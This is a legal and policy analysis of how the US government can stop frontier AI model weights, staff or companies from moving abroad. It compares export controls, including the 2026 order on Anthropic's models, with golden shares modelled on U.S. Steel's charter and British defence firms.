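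The comparison is good but has limits. The exclusion applies to foreigners inside the United States, and sending a program abroad can be an export whether or not anyone can read its code. But no copy of Fable 5 went abroad in any form. Distillation produces a different model that behaves somewhat like the original, without revealing the original's weights. An adversary may not care about the difference, but the definition of release depends on it. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it would be a better reason to restrict suspicious high-volume accounts than to cut off every foreigner.

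Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use certain items. Suppose one Brazilian customer asks the example company's Model A for a recipe, and another gets detailed instructions for building a controlled device. The second answer might well be an export, since the customer receives controlled information. This theory would support licensing certain answers, or requiring filters that block them. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

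The government's case was strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both regard weights as the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology, and an engineer who can open the file has direct access to them. The claim that Anthropic was exporting a model is weak for the far larger number of people who only typed questions.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

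On June 23, Legion, a US company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington. The company used Fable 5 to build its product and employed Canadian developers in Canada, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials," which a separate emergency-powers law protects from government restriction.

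Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a model is an export. A company that receives a similar letter would have to argue the question from the beginning while its product was offline.

Commerce has not written the theory behind the June order into a general rule, and the BIS rule of November 2026 put no new control on models. Mayer Brown had suggested a middle course in which BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

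The government has also restricted a release without a public order. On the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had already called for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether officials could compel the next developer to take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," as quoted by S&P Global (2026).

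### Speed, secrecy and bargaining power

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic an hour and a half to prepare, compared with four months for companies under the Diffusion Rule. Part of that speed came from leaving out the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications but, Kessler testified, do not have to formally approve is-informed letters. This is an advantage in an emergency, but it also means that fewer people can catch a mistake before a letter goes out.

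The order also reached further than the Diffusion Rule. It covered Anthropic's permanent foreign staff and foreigners who used the models through apps and APIs, two groups that BIS had not restricted in 2025. Rozenshtein warned that shutting out foreign researchers could remove some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried officials, and eventually make it harder for US developers to recruit abroad. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5.

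A similar letter about Model A would stop the example company from offering the model to customers abroad, sending the weights to its London subsidiary, or giving a copy to its hosting partner in the United Arab Emirates. Its foreign researchers in California would also lose access. The company could still sell itself to the foreign buyer, as long as nobody passed the model to the new owner, and could plan to train its next model abroad.

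The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it, and saw its terms because journalists obtained a copy. If Commerce sent a letter about a model not yet on sale, the public might never find out. That no other letter is known is therefore weak evidence that Commerce has not sent one.

The export control letter also gave the government something to bargain with. In a later letter, dated June 26, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases." Four days later, as the controls ended, the company promised officials early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and some of them were, but it made them in the same weeks that it needed Lutnick's permission to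 put its best models back on sale.

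## How a government golden share blocks a transfer abroad

A year before Lutnick sent his letters to Anthropic, the US government received one special share in U.S. Steel. The company now needs consent from the president or an official the president chooses before it can make certain decisions. U.S. Steel's charter is the best-documented American example of a golden share, though the company does not develop AI models. The government has had almost eighteen months to use the share.

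### How the government got the share

Britain introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatized companies from hostile foreign takeovers, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). A government can write a golden share into a state-owned company's rules before selling the company. U.S. Steel was already private, so the US government needed something to bargain with to get one.

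The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, and the president can prohibit a deal that threatens national security. President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and issue the golden share. Cooley and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Weil, believe CFIUS had never required a golden share from a buyer before. They see nothing to stop the committee from demanding more such shares. David Plotinsky, a former head of the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global, "It is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews."

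CFIUS can act only when a foreign investor is involved. The foreign buyer's offer for the example company would let the government bargain for a golden share, as it did with U.S. Steel. Until then, officials would have to bargain with something else, such as a grant, a contract or a permit.

### Who holds it

The government received one share of Class G (for gold) preferred stock, according to press reports summarized by the law firm Cravath. Nobody can sell or transfer the share, and it pays nothing. Preferred stock is a class of shares with its own rights, so a single share can carry powers that millions of ordinary shares lack. The company sets out those rights in its charter, the founding document it files with a state government.

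Under its June 2025 charter, U.S. Steel needs written consent from Donald J. Trump or his designee while he is president. At any other time, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce Departments, the agencies that monitor the security agreement. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the passage in full. The charter's wording contradicts the White House's statement to reporters that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is," as quoted in Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*. The practical difference may be small, though, because a later president could tell both departments what to do.

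In his November *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds the golden share himself. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers, so U.S. Steel's requests go to the department that also runs export licensing.

### What needs consent

The table gives the main reserved matters in the June 2025 charter, with the nearest equivalent at an AI developer.

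| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Until | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name | No end date | Moving the headquarters |
| Move its legal domicile outside the United States | No end date | Becoming a foreign company |
| Cut or delay promised investments | No end date | Canceling a planned US data center |
| Close, idle or sell its Granite City plant | June 18, 2027 | Closing a particular US laboratory |
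| Close, idle or sell its other listed plants | June 18, 2035 | Closing any US laboratory |
| Cut employees' base salaries | June 18, 2030 | Cutting researchers' pay |
| Make a significant purchase of a US competitor | No end date | Buying a US competitor |
| Take direct aid from the Japanese government | No end date | Taking money from a foreign state |

The list goes well beyond keeping the company in the country. It also covers steel prices, the company's response to trade disputes and its sources of raw materials.

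Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel may not "change the Corporation's domicile to a jurisdiction other than" a US state, commonwealth, district or territory. Domicile here means the place whose law creates the company and governs its internal affairs, so a company can change it without moving any employees.

The companies' summary of the deal, which Cooley and colleagues reproduce, also lists consent rights over "Transfer of production or jobs outside of the United States." The June charter does not include this item. It is presumably in the national security agreement, which the companies have not published in full. Trump's November letter cites a newer, sixth version of the charter, so its list of consent rights may have changed since June.

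The June list also does not restrict who may own U.S. Steel. If Nippon Steel sold all its shares to another foreign company, the charter would not require consent, although CFIUS could review the sale and the unpublished agreement may restrict it. A golden share copied from this list would therefore not stop the example company's owners from selling to the foreign buyer.

### Void acts, and copies that exist anyway

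Under the charter, an act without the required consent is "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect," meaning that it is void from the beginning and beyond the company's powers. U.S. Steel is a Delaware corporation, so the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, can decide what the charter means and whether the company has broken it. The holder could ask the court to declare an act void or, better, to forbid it in advance.

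Under Delaware law, a company can often repair a voidable act by approving it later or by behaving as if it were valid. In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), which concerned a limited liability company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that such repair is impossible if the company's governing agreement makes unapproved acts void. A court would probably read a corporate charter the same way. A business that signed an unapproved contract with U.S. Steel in good faith could therefore have no contract.

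If a party breaches the national security agreement, CFIUS can impose a fine, and the president can direct the Attorney General to seek an order from a federal district court. If only that agreement bans moving production abroad, the government would have to rely on these remedies, and a transfer without consent would not automatically be void.

Declaring an act void works well when the act consists entirely of legal steps. If the example company had the same charter clause and tried to become a Canadian corporation without consent, the change would consist of votes and filings, and a Delaware court could treat the company as still American. But if the company sent Model A's weights to its hosting partner in the United Arab Emirates, the court could declare the hosting contract void, but the file would still be on the partner's servers. A judge could order the example company to get the file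 back or delete it, but would have little power over a foreign partner with no assets in the United States, and nobody could be sure that no other copy existed.

For model weights, then, the holder has to act before the transfer, and to do that it has to know about the plan.

### A seat on the board

The golden share lets the president appoint one director of U.S. Steel. Trump chose David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Directors see board papers and, under Delaware law, can inspect company records for purposes related to the job. But Shapiro also owes duties to the company, which may limit what he can pass on to the government, and he has only one vote.

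A golden share suits a steel company better than an AI developer. Closing a steel plant takes months of planning, and workers learn about it. An engineer can copy model weights to a server in London in an afternoon, normally without any board discussion. The published terms of the U.S. Steel share include no right to advance notice or regular reports, although the security agreement may contain one. Without such a right, an AI golden share would depend mostly on the company reporting transfers honestly.

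### How the government gives consent or loses the right

U.S. Steel needs written consent, so an official's silence or an informal phone call should not be enough. The company cannot remove this requirement on its own, because amending the charter also requires consent. It also cannot avoid the requirement by merging into a new company with a different charter, because the ban covers changes made "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise."

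Some of the rights expire on the dates in the table. Lutnick called the share "perpetual," but the charter allows for changes under one article of the security agreement. Trump's order approving the deal also kept the clause that lets a president revise the decision. Cooley and colleagues point out that Trump had used this clause to reopen Biden's prohibition, so a later president could reopen Trump's approval too. If that president wanted to remove the share, the government could also consent to a charter without it.

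### Granite City

The first known test of the golden share came within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that the plant would close in November, though the company would keep paying them. Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the closure. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely." AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) summarizes this account from the Wall Street Journal.

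Burritt has since denied that Trump vetoed the closure. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen, and he acknowledged that closing a plant would require approval. Asked in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, Lutnick answered "a little bit" and described its approach as "noses in, fingers out," but he indicated that a formal veto had not been necessary, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

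These accounts are consistent if U.S. Steel gave up its plan after the warning, before anyone had to refuse a written request. The charter forbade closing or idling Granite City before June 2027, but made an exception for temporary idling. The company might have argued that stopping work while paying the workers fell under that exception. It did not contest the warning, and no court has yet interpreted the share's terms.

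The Granite City case shows that a golden share can change a decision when the plan is public and the government cares about the result. It is weaker evidence for AI, because a transfer could be complete before any official heard of it.

Little has happened since. Burritt said in April 2026 that the share had not altered the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), though he has good reason not to criticize a president who can veto his plans. When U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers union negotiated a new contract that fall, labor experts told Bloomberg Law that the share gave the union some job protections it would normally have had to bargain for. But it did not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, one of the union's main fears, according to Portside's reprint of the article, *United Steelworker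 Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). In November the two sides reached a tentative contract with $4.5 billion of investment at union sites. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports that the union said this offered more security than the national security agreement alone.

### British shares in defense companies

The British government holds special shares with a face value of £1 in two defense companies. BAE Systems builds warships and combat aircraft, and Rolls-Royce makes jet engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The shares carry no ordinary vote, but they prevent each company from changing certain clauses in its articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter, without the government's consent.

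The articles of BAE and Rolls-Royce prevent any single foreign shareholder, or group of foreigners acting together, from holding more than 15 percent of the voting shares. BAE's articles also require a British chief executive and a board with a British majority. Rolls-Royce's articles also restrict some sales of parts of its business.

The British shares mostly control who owns and runs the company, while the U.S. Steel share controls what the company does. British-style clauses would keep the foreign buyer from taking over the example company, but they would not stop it from sending Model A to London or Abu Dhabi. BAE's special share, similarly, has not prevented the company from building a large business in the United States. Britain relies on export licenses to keep military technology from leaving.

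European courts have limited the powers that golden shares can give governments. Cooley and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice found several of these shares illegal because they restricted the free movement of capital without good reason. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA. In 2002, however, it upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could object only to certain decisions, within a short deadline and to protect energy supplies, and the companies could challenge an objection in court. A French or German golden share in a leading AI developer would probably need similar limits, unless the government could rely on an exception for national security.

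### Would "transfer production" cover model weights?

A golden share that lets the government veto transfers of production or jobs abroad probably would not stop a company from copying an AI model to a foreign server. Transferring something normally means moving it, so that less of it remains behind. When a steelmaker transfers production to Mexico, an American plant makes less steel. When an AI company in California copies a model to London, its American servers can still run the model and nobody in California loses a job.

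The government could argue that an AI company's product is the answers its models give, and that a copy of a model running in London produces them abroad. That argument would be good if the company shut down American servers and served the same customers from London, but weaker if the London copy served new customers, because no existing production would have moved. Delaware courts also expect the special rights of preferred stock to be stated clearly, so a judge would be reluctant to interpret terms written for steel mills broadly enough to cover AI models.

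The same wording on transfers of jobs and production might be more effective against other steps. Moving a research team to London would transfer jobs. Training the next model abroad might count as transferring production, but the company could argue that it had never begun to produce that model at home.

A clause written for weights could read:

> Without the Holder's prior written consent, the Corporation shall not place a copy of Protected Weights outside the United States, give any foreign-owned company possession of a copy, or publish one, and shall ensure that no company it controls does any of these things. "Protected Weights" means all or a substantial part of the learned parameters, in any form, of any model whose weights the Corporation has not published, including encrypted, compressed or further-trained versions. The Corporation shall give the Holder thirty days' written notice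 of any such step. It need not seek consent to answer users abroad with a model running in the United States.

The clause covers placing a copy abroad even if the original stays at home. The notice period gives the holder time to go to court before the company acts. The example company would object that the definition covers every small experimental model. The two sides could settle this with a list of named models.

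### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

No public record shows that the US government holds a veto over any AI model developer. The second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies by early December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. CBS describes six of these stakes. None is in an AI developer, and only the one in U.S. Steel gives the government a veto.

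The proposals for AI developers concern ordinary shares. Talks about a government stake in OpenAI were reported in June 2026, when the details were not final (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). That month, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the Trump administration. Trump later told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

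Not all officials support government stakes in AI companies. Asked in September whether the government should own parts of them, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "I hope not," BOL News reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, imposing a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). An independent commission would manage the shares and use their votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people," according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders).

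The size of that voting bloc depends on how one reads the tax. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, a company must pay 50 percent of its outstanding equity in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 more, the government holds 50 of 150, or a third. For the government to hold half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares. Delaware law generally requires a majority of all voting shares to approve a merger, so if each share has one vote, a half stake could block a merger by itself but a third could not.

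According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027. A new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Why a 5 percent stake carries no veto

Shareholders vote on only a few things, mainly the election of directors, mergers, changes to the charter and the sale of nearly all the company's assets. If the government held 5 percent of the votes, the other shareholders could outvote it on any of these. The board and its managers decide everything else, including where to store model weights, so they could copy the weights to a London subsidiary without a shareholder vote.

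The government's stake in Intel is almost twice that size but gives it even less influence. Intel's filing describes the 9.9 percent stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

A minority owner can sometimes block a vote that needs more than a simple majority. In 2015, the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent, and used the larger stake to defeat a resolution on voting rights, according to the think tank R Street. The resolution needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If owners of only half the shares vote, a holder of 20 percent casts 40 percent of the votes, which is enough to block it. R Street calls this a golden share, but France had to buy its blocking power on the market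 and could use it only in shareholder votes.

A 5 percent stake could come with a veto if the company agreed to write one into its charter. The veto would come from the charter, so the government could have the same power with a single share worth nothing.

### Arguments for and against

Lutnick defends the U.S. Steel share by arguing that a company normally tries to maximize profit, while the government wants to "maximize mission." The share forces managers to weigh that mission against profit. For AI, the share's chief advantage is that the decisions that need government approval can include ones export law doesn't cover. Unlike a promise from the current management, the charter also binds future owners.

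Because a golden share pays the government nothing, it avoids one problem with ordinary public stakes. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that owning large stakes makes corporate influence on the government more likely. It cites Norway, where the government's dependence on the oil companies it invests in has inhibited action on climate change.

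The main objection is political interference. R Street warns that a government with influence over an AI company could shape its models' answers, and so what people believe. A veto over weights transfers gives officials no formal power over those answers, but they could still ask for favors in return for consent, and the connection may be impossible to prove. The parties in the Granite City episode settled without a formal decision, which shows how little of such bargaining would appear on the record.

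Personal control makes the problem worse. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, says company strategy could swing with each election, as regulators' policies do. This would be costly for an AI developer that plans data centers years ahead. Cooley and colleagues think the precedent lets CFIUS "effectively nationalize" many US businesses, and they add that foreign investors, even from allied countries, cannot know when the committee will next demand a share.

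A golden share could also reduce trust in a developer abroad. Techdirt recalls that Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, had promised a bill to remove companies with a "Chinese golden share" from American stock exchanges. Foreign governments could apply the same reasoning to an American AI developer whose charter gave the president a veto. A bank in Frankfurt might reasonably ask whether Washington could use the share to make the developer close its European servers. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models already gave the bank reason to ask, but a golden share would make the government's power over the company permanent.

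A government could limit the damage by following the example of the Belgian shares. It could confine its veto to weights transfers and moves abroad, decide within a fixed period, give written reasons and accept court review. Foreign customers would then know what the state could block. The government would lose some freedom to bargain over other matters, so it might not offer these terms unless a court or legislature required them.

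## Foreign subsidiaries, staff and moving the company abroad

Many leading AI developers are groups of companies with laboratories in several countries. In June 2023, OpenAI announced that it would open its first office outside the United States in London, with research and engineering staff. In December 2024, it announced another in Zurich and hired three senior researchers from Google DeepMind to start it. Google bought the British company DeepMind in January 2014, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, still has its headquarters in London. Moving a headquarters abroad is rarer, though Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025.

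To keep such a group, a government has to bind companies and people in places where its courts have little power. The example company could copy Model A to London, train its next model there, lose its researchers to a foreign employer, or move or sell itself. The export results below apply the repealed AI Diffusion Rule as BIS wrote it, and the golden share results start from U.S. Steel's June 2025 charter.

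### Copying Model A to London

Under License Exception AIA, the example company could have copied Model A to its London subsidiary without a license, as long as the storage was secure enough, because the company at the top of the group was American.

The London subsidiary could also have put its Indian and Chinese staff to work on Model A without licenses. If an engineer from India opens controlled weights in London, the EAR treats this as a reexport to India, known as a deemed reexport. But the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its exemption for permanent employees to deemed reexports. The rule did not limit how much of its research the group did in Britain.

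U.S. Steel's charter would not have stopped the copy either. The text that Techdirt reprints has no clause on moving technology abroad. In his November letter, Trump said the share was meant to ensure that U.S. Steel "continues operating its United States-based production facilities," and copying a file to London would not close any of those facilities.

If the charter required consent before the company placed weights abroad, the parent could not lawfully send the file without it. But a London engineer with the right password could still download Model A from a server in California, and the parent could then argue that a different company had made the copy.

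### Why the subsidiary counts as a different company

Each company is a separate legal person with its own property, contracts and debts, even if another company owns all its shares. British courts have applied this principle, called separate legal personality, since *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court described it as deeply ingrained. A parent company controls a subsidiary mainly through its shareholder votes, which let it replace the directors and, with a large enough majority, amend the subsidiary's articles. The directors still run the subsidiary and owe their duties to it.

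A charter binds the company that adopted it. U.S. Steel's list of reserved matters starts with "The Corporation shall not" and never mentions subsidiaries. The charter also forbids indirect breaches, but lawyers mostly use such wording to stop a company from using a merger to remove the rights of its preferred stock, as in the Delaware case *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). A judge might apply this wording to a parent that told its subsidiary to do something the parent could not do itself. That would be harder if the London staff had acted on their own.

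A government veto usually covers subsidiaries through a group-wide covenant. The parent promises in its charter that no company it controls will take a listed step without the government's consent. If a London subsidiary copies the weights anyway, the parent has broken its charter. A Delaware court could then order the parent to use its votes as a shareholder of the subsidiary, for example to replace directors who refuse to delete the copy. Any contract the subsidiary had signed would remain valid, because the charter binds only the parent.

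The government could also take a special share in the London subsidiary and write the consent right into its articles. This would bind the subsidiary directly, but under Britain's Companies Act 2006, someone who deals with a company in good faith can rely on its directors' authority even if the articles restrict it. A hosting contract that the U.S. Steel wording would make void could therefore be binding if the London subsidiary had signed it.

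France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, created in 1993, let the government block the sale of a controlling stake in four named subsidiaries, including one in Gabon and one in Congo. This power did not extend to what the subsidiaries did with their oil. The European Court of Justice ruled against the golden share in 2002 because the government had not set precise criteria for using it.

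Even a group-wide covenant can leave gaps. The example company could put its London laboratory into a joint venture and keep exactly half the shares, which might not count as control under the covenant's definition. Its shareholders could also set up a sister company in Canada, which they would own directly, and let it hire the researchers. A covenant about subsidiaries would not cover the sister company, so a careful drafter would also require consent before the example company gave or licensed anything to a business with the same owners.

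### Training the next model in Britain

Suppose the London subsidiary trains a closed model, Model C, with 4 × 10^26 operations on chips made with US technology. No weights leave the United States, so an ordinary export control would not apply. The foreign direct product rule for weights would still have made Model C subject to the EAR.

That would not have brought the model to America, and in most cases the group would not have needed a license. The subsidiary could have kept the weights in London, where it had made them. It could also have sent them to California, because only a transfer between two foreign countries counts as a reexport. Any other transfer fell under the same rules as for Model A.

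BIS would probably have known about the computing cluster before the subsidiary finished training. The exporter had to file the subsidiary's AIA certificate with BIS once the subsidiary's chips reached a total processing performance (the official measure of chip capacity) of 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many H100s would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations, so a subsidiary training a model above that threshold in a reasonable time would usually have needed enough chips to trigger the filing.

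The rule did limit how much computing power some groups could move abroad. A company with a standing authorization had to keep half of its AI computing power in the United States, and BIS counted the chips of the whole group, including subsidiaries and parents. The company could install no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the listed partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. But the London subsidiary could have received its chips under AIA without that authorization, so a group that built only in partner countries could have avoided these limits.

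A golden share would have even less direct effect on Model C, because a veto on transferring weights does not apply to weights that the subsidiary creates in London. U.S. Steel also needs consent to cut or delay its promised investments, but an AI developer could keep a similar promise to build in the United States and still build a second cluster in London.

The parent would have to pay for the London cluster, however, and the charter could make that decision a reserved matter. It could require consent before the company funds a training run abroad above a stated number of operations, or lets any company it controls begin one. A government director would have a reasonable chance of learning of such an expense in advance. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the U.S. Steel share lets the government appoint and remove a director. But that director sits on the parent's board, so a large subsidiary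 with its own income could plan a training run without the director seeing the documents.

A foreign subsidiary's host government can interfere with either export controls or a share veto. In June 1982, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Dresser Industries told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. The French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them anyway, and it did. Washington barred the subsidiary from receiving American goods and technology, then lifted the pipeline sanctions in November. British ministers have a similar power under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. If they used it for Model C, the British subsidiary would have to choose between obeying British law and keeping its parent's promises to Washington.

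### Researchers who leave

AI researchers change employers often, and some go to foreign companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at the Chinese company ByteDance. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of that year to start a company in Paris. Three researchers opened OpenAI's Zurich office and moved to Meta about six months later.

Suppose five of the example company's best researchers leave California to join a developer in Paris. They would not need an export license to leave. The deemed export rule applies only inside the United States, and the 2025 rule exempted permanent staff from it anyway. If one of them took a copy of Model A to Paris, that would be an export and probably also theft. The export would need a license unless the new employer qualified for AIA and stored the file securely.

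ECCN 4E091 did not cover the researchers' know-how, but BIS could write a rule restricting whom they could help. In October 2022, it began requiring US citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips. Within days, ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The 2022 rule targeted support for particular factories in one country, however, and a rule that stopped an American from joining an AI laboratory in Paris would be much harder to defend. It would also not cover a French researcher who had gone home.

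A golden share does not bind the researchers, because they are not parties to the charter. The state could require the example company to keep up its research salaries, as the U.S. Steel charter does for base pay. That would prevent the company from driving researchers away by cutting their pay, but a foreign rival could still offer them more.

The government's share could do more if the company agreed to the departures. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI developer, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. If a Paris developer offered the example company a similar deal, the company would have to sign a license and perhaps release the researchers from confidentiality obligations. The company's charter could require the government's consent to both. Without such a deal, the researchers could still resign one by one.

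Ordinary law offers the company little more help. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets courts protect secrets, but it does not let them stop someone from taking a job, and they cannot restrict the new job merely because of what the person knows. Criminal law can punish people who take files. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files on AI computing while he was building a business in China. Prosecutors could prove the case because he had uploaded the files, and they would have found it much harder if he had relied on his memory.

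### Reincorporating, moving and selling

The parent can become foreign in several ways. The 2025 rule depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, while the U.S. Steel charter restricts both the company's headquarters and its domicile, the place whose law governs it. The table assumes that the example company has copied the U.S. Steel clauses on domicile and headquarters but has no clause on ownership.

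| Step | Consent under the charter | Effect under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Become a Canadian corporation, with the headquarters still in California | Needed | None |
| Move the headquarters to Toronto | Needed | AIA still available |
| Move the headquarters to Abu Dhabi | Needed | AIA lost, and the foreign staff's exemption with it |
| Sell all the shares to a Japanese company | Not needed | AIA still available |
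| Sell all the shares to a Brazilian company | Not needed | AIA lost, but the staff exemption stays |

The export rule did not forbid any of these steps. But after moving to Abu Dhabi, the company would have needed licenses to send Model A to its new headquarters and to let its foreign researchers in California keep working on it. It could have reduced this burden by employing the researchers through an American subsidiary headquartered in San Francisco, because the staff exemption covered anyone whose direct employer had its headquarters in a listed partner country, wherever the parent was based. BIS did not define "headquarters", so a company with executives in both cities would have had some room to argue about where its headquarters was.

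The golden share works best when the company tries to change its legal home, but even there the U.S. Steel clause leaves a gap. It forbids the corporation to change its own domicile, but a foreign company could become its parent while the corporation stayed in Delaware. In January 2015, a new Irish company became the parent of Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, while the main offices stayed in Minnesota. Tax law discourages companies from simply adding a foreign parent, because the United States generally still taxes the new parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it. Medtronic avoided that by combining with a large Irish competitor.

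A drafter can close the gap with a veto on any change in the ultimate parent. This is straightforward for a merger, which the company's own board has to approve. But a buyer can also make an offer directly to shareholders, and a clause that binds only the corporation may not stop them from selling. Delaware law lets a charter restrict share transfers, but a new restriction binds existing shares only if their holders agree to it or vote for it. A government would therefore do better to ask for an ownership clause before a developer has thousands of shareholders. Without one, the government's main way of stopping a sale is CFIUS review.

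The U.S. Steel deal addresses ownership partly by contract. According to the Associated Press, Nippon Steel signed the national security agreement along with its American subsidiary, so the government has promises from the parent as well. Such promises would matter for an AI developer, because a golden share in the example company would not stop its new owner from using the company's earnings to train a better model in the owner's laboratories abroad.

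The ultimate parent test also produced some odd results. Under that test, DeepMind became part of an American group when it was sold in 2014, though its researchers stayed in London. A British official trying to keep AI capability at home might object that Britain had lost control of its best AI laboratory, but an American official applying the 2025 rule would have had no concerns before or after the sale.

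Once sold to a Brazilian company, the example company would have been an American subsidiary of a foreign group. If it had rented computing power from a US cloud provider to train Model C, BIS would have expected the provider to ask whether the company planned to export the weights. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes BIS's warning about such cases as a way to help providers spot the risk that weights would end up abroad.

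A Chinese buyer would cause more difficulty, even under current rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to give companies with Chinese parents computing power with a total processing performance above 12 million. That is about 760 H100 chips, which is very little for a leading developer. The rule can also apply to chips already in foreign data centers. If a Chinese company bought the example company, the American staff and offices would not change, but foreign data centers could no longer freely rent it the computing power it needed.

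### Which instrument binds the group better

An export rule binds a corporate group better than a golden share does when the target is as definite as a weights file. The rule applies to whichever company holds the file, so the group cannot escape it by using a joint venture, a sister company or a new owner. The 2025 rule let American groups move weights fairly freely among their own companies, but BIS could have required a license for those transfers too if it had wanted to keep the weights at home. An export rule would also need to cover models trained abroad, as section 734.9(l) did, or a group could avoid it by moving its next training run overseas.

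A golden share works better than export controls for decisions that don't involve exporting a file, such as moving the headquarters, selling the company or training the next model in London. But it would have to bind every company the parent controls, cover a change in the ultimate parent, require consent before the group pays for large training runs abroad, and give the government a right to advance notice. Under the wording of U.S. Steel's golden share, a competent lawyer could carry out most of these decisions through a subsidiary or a new holding company.

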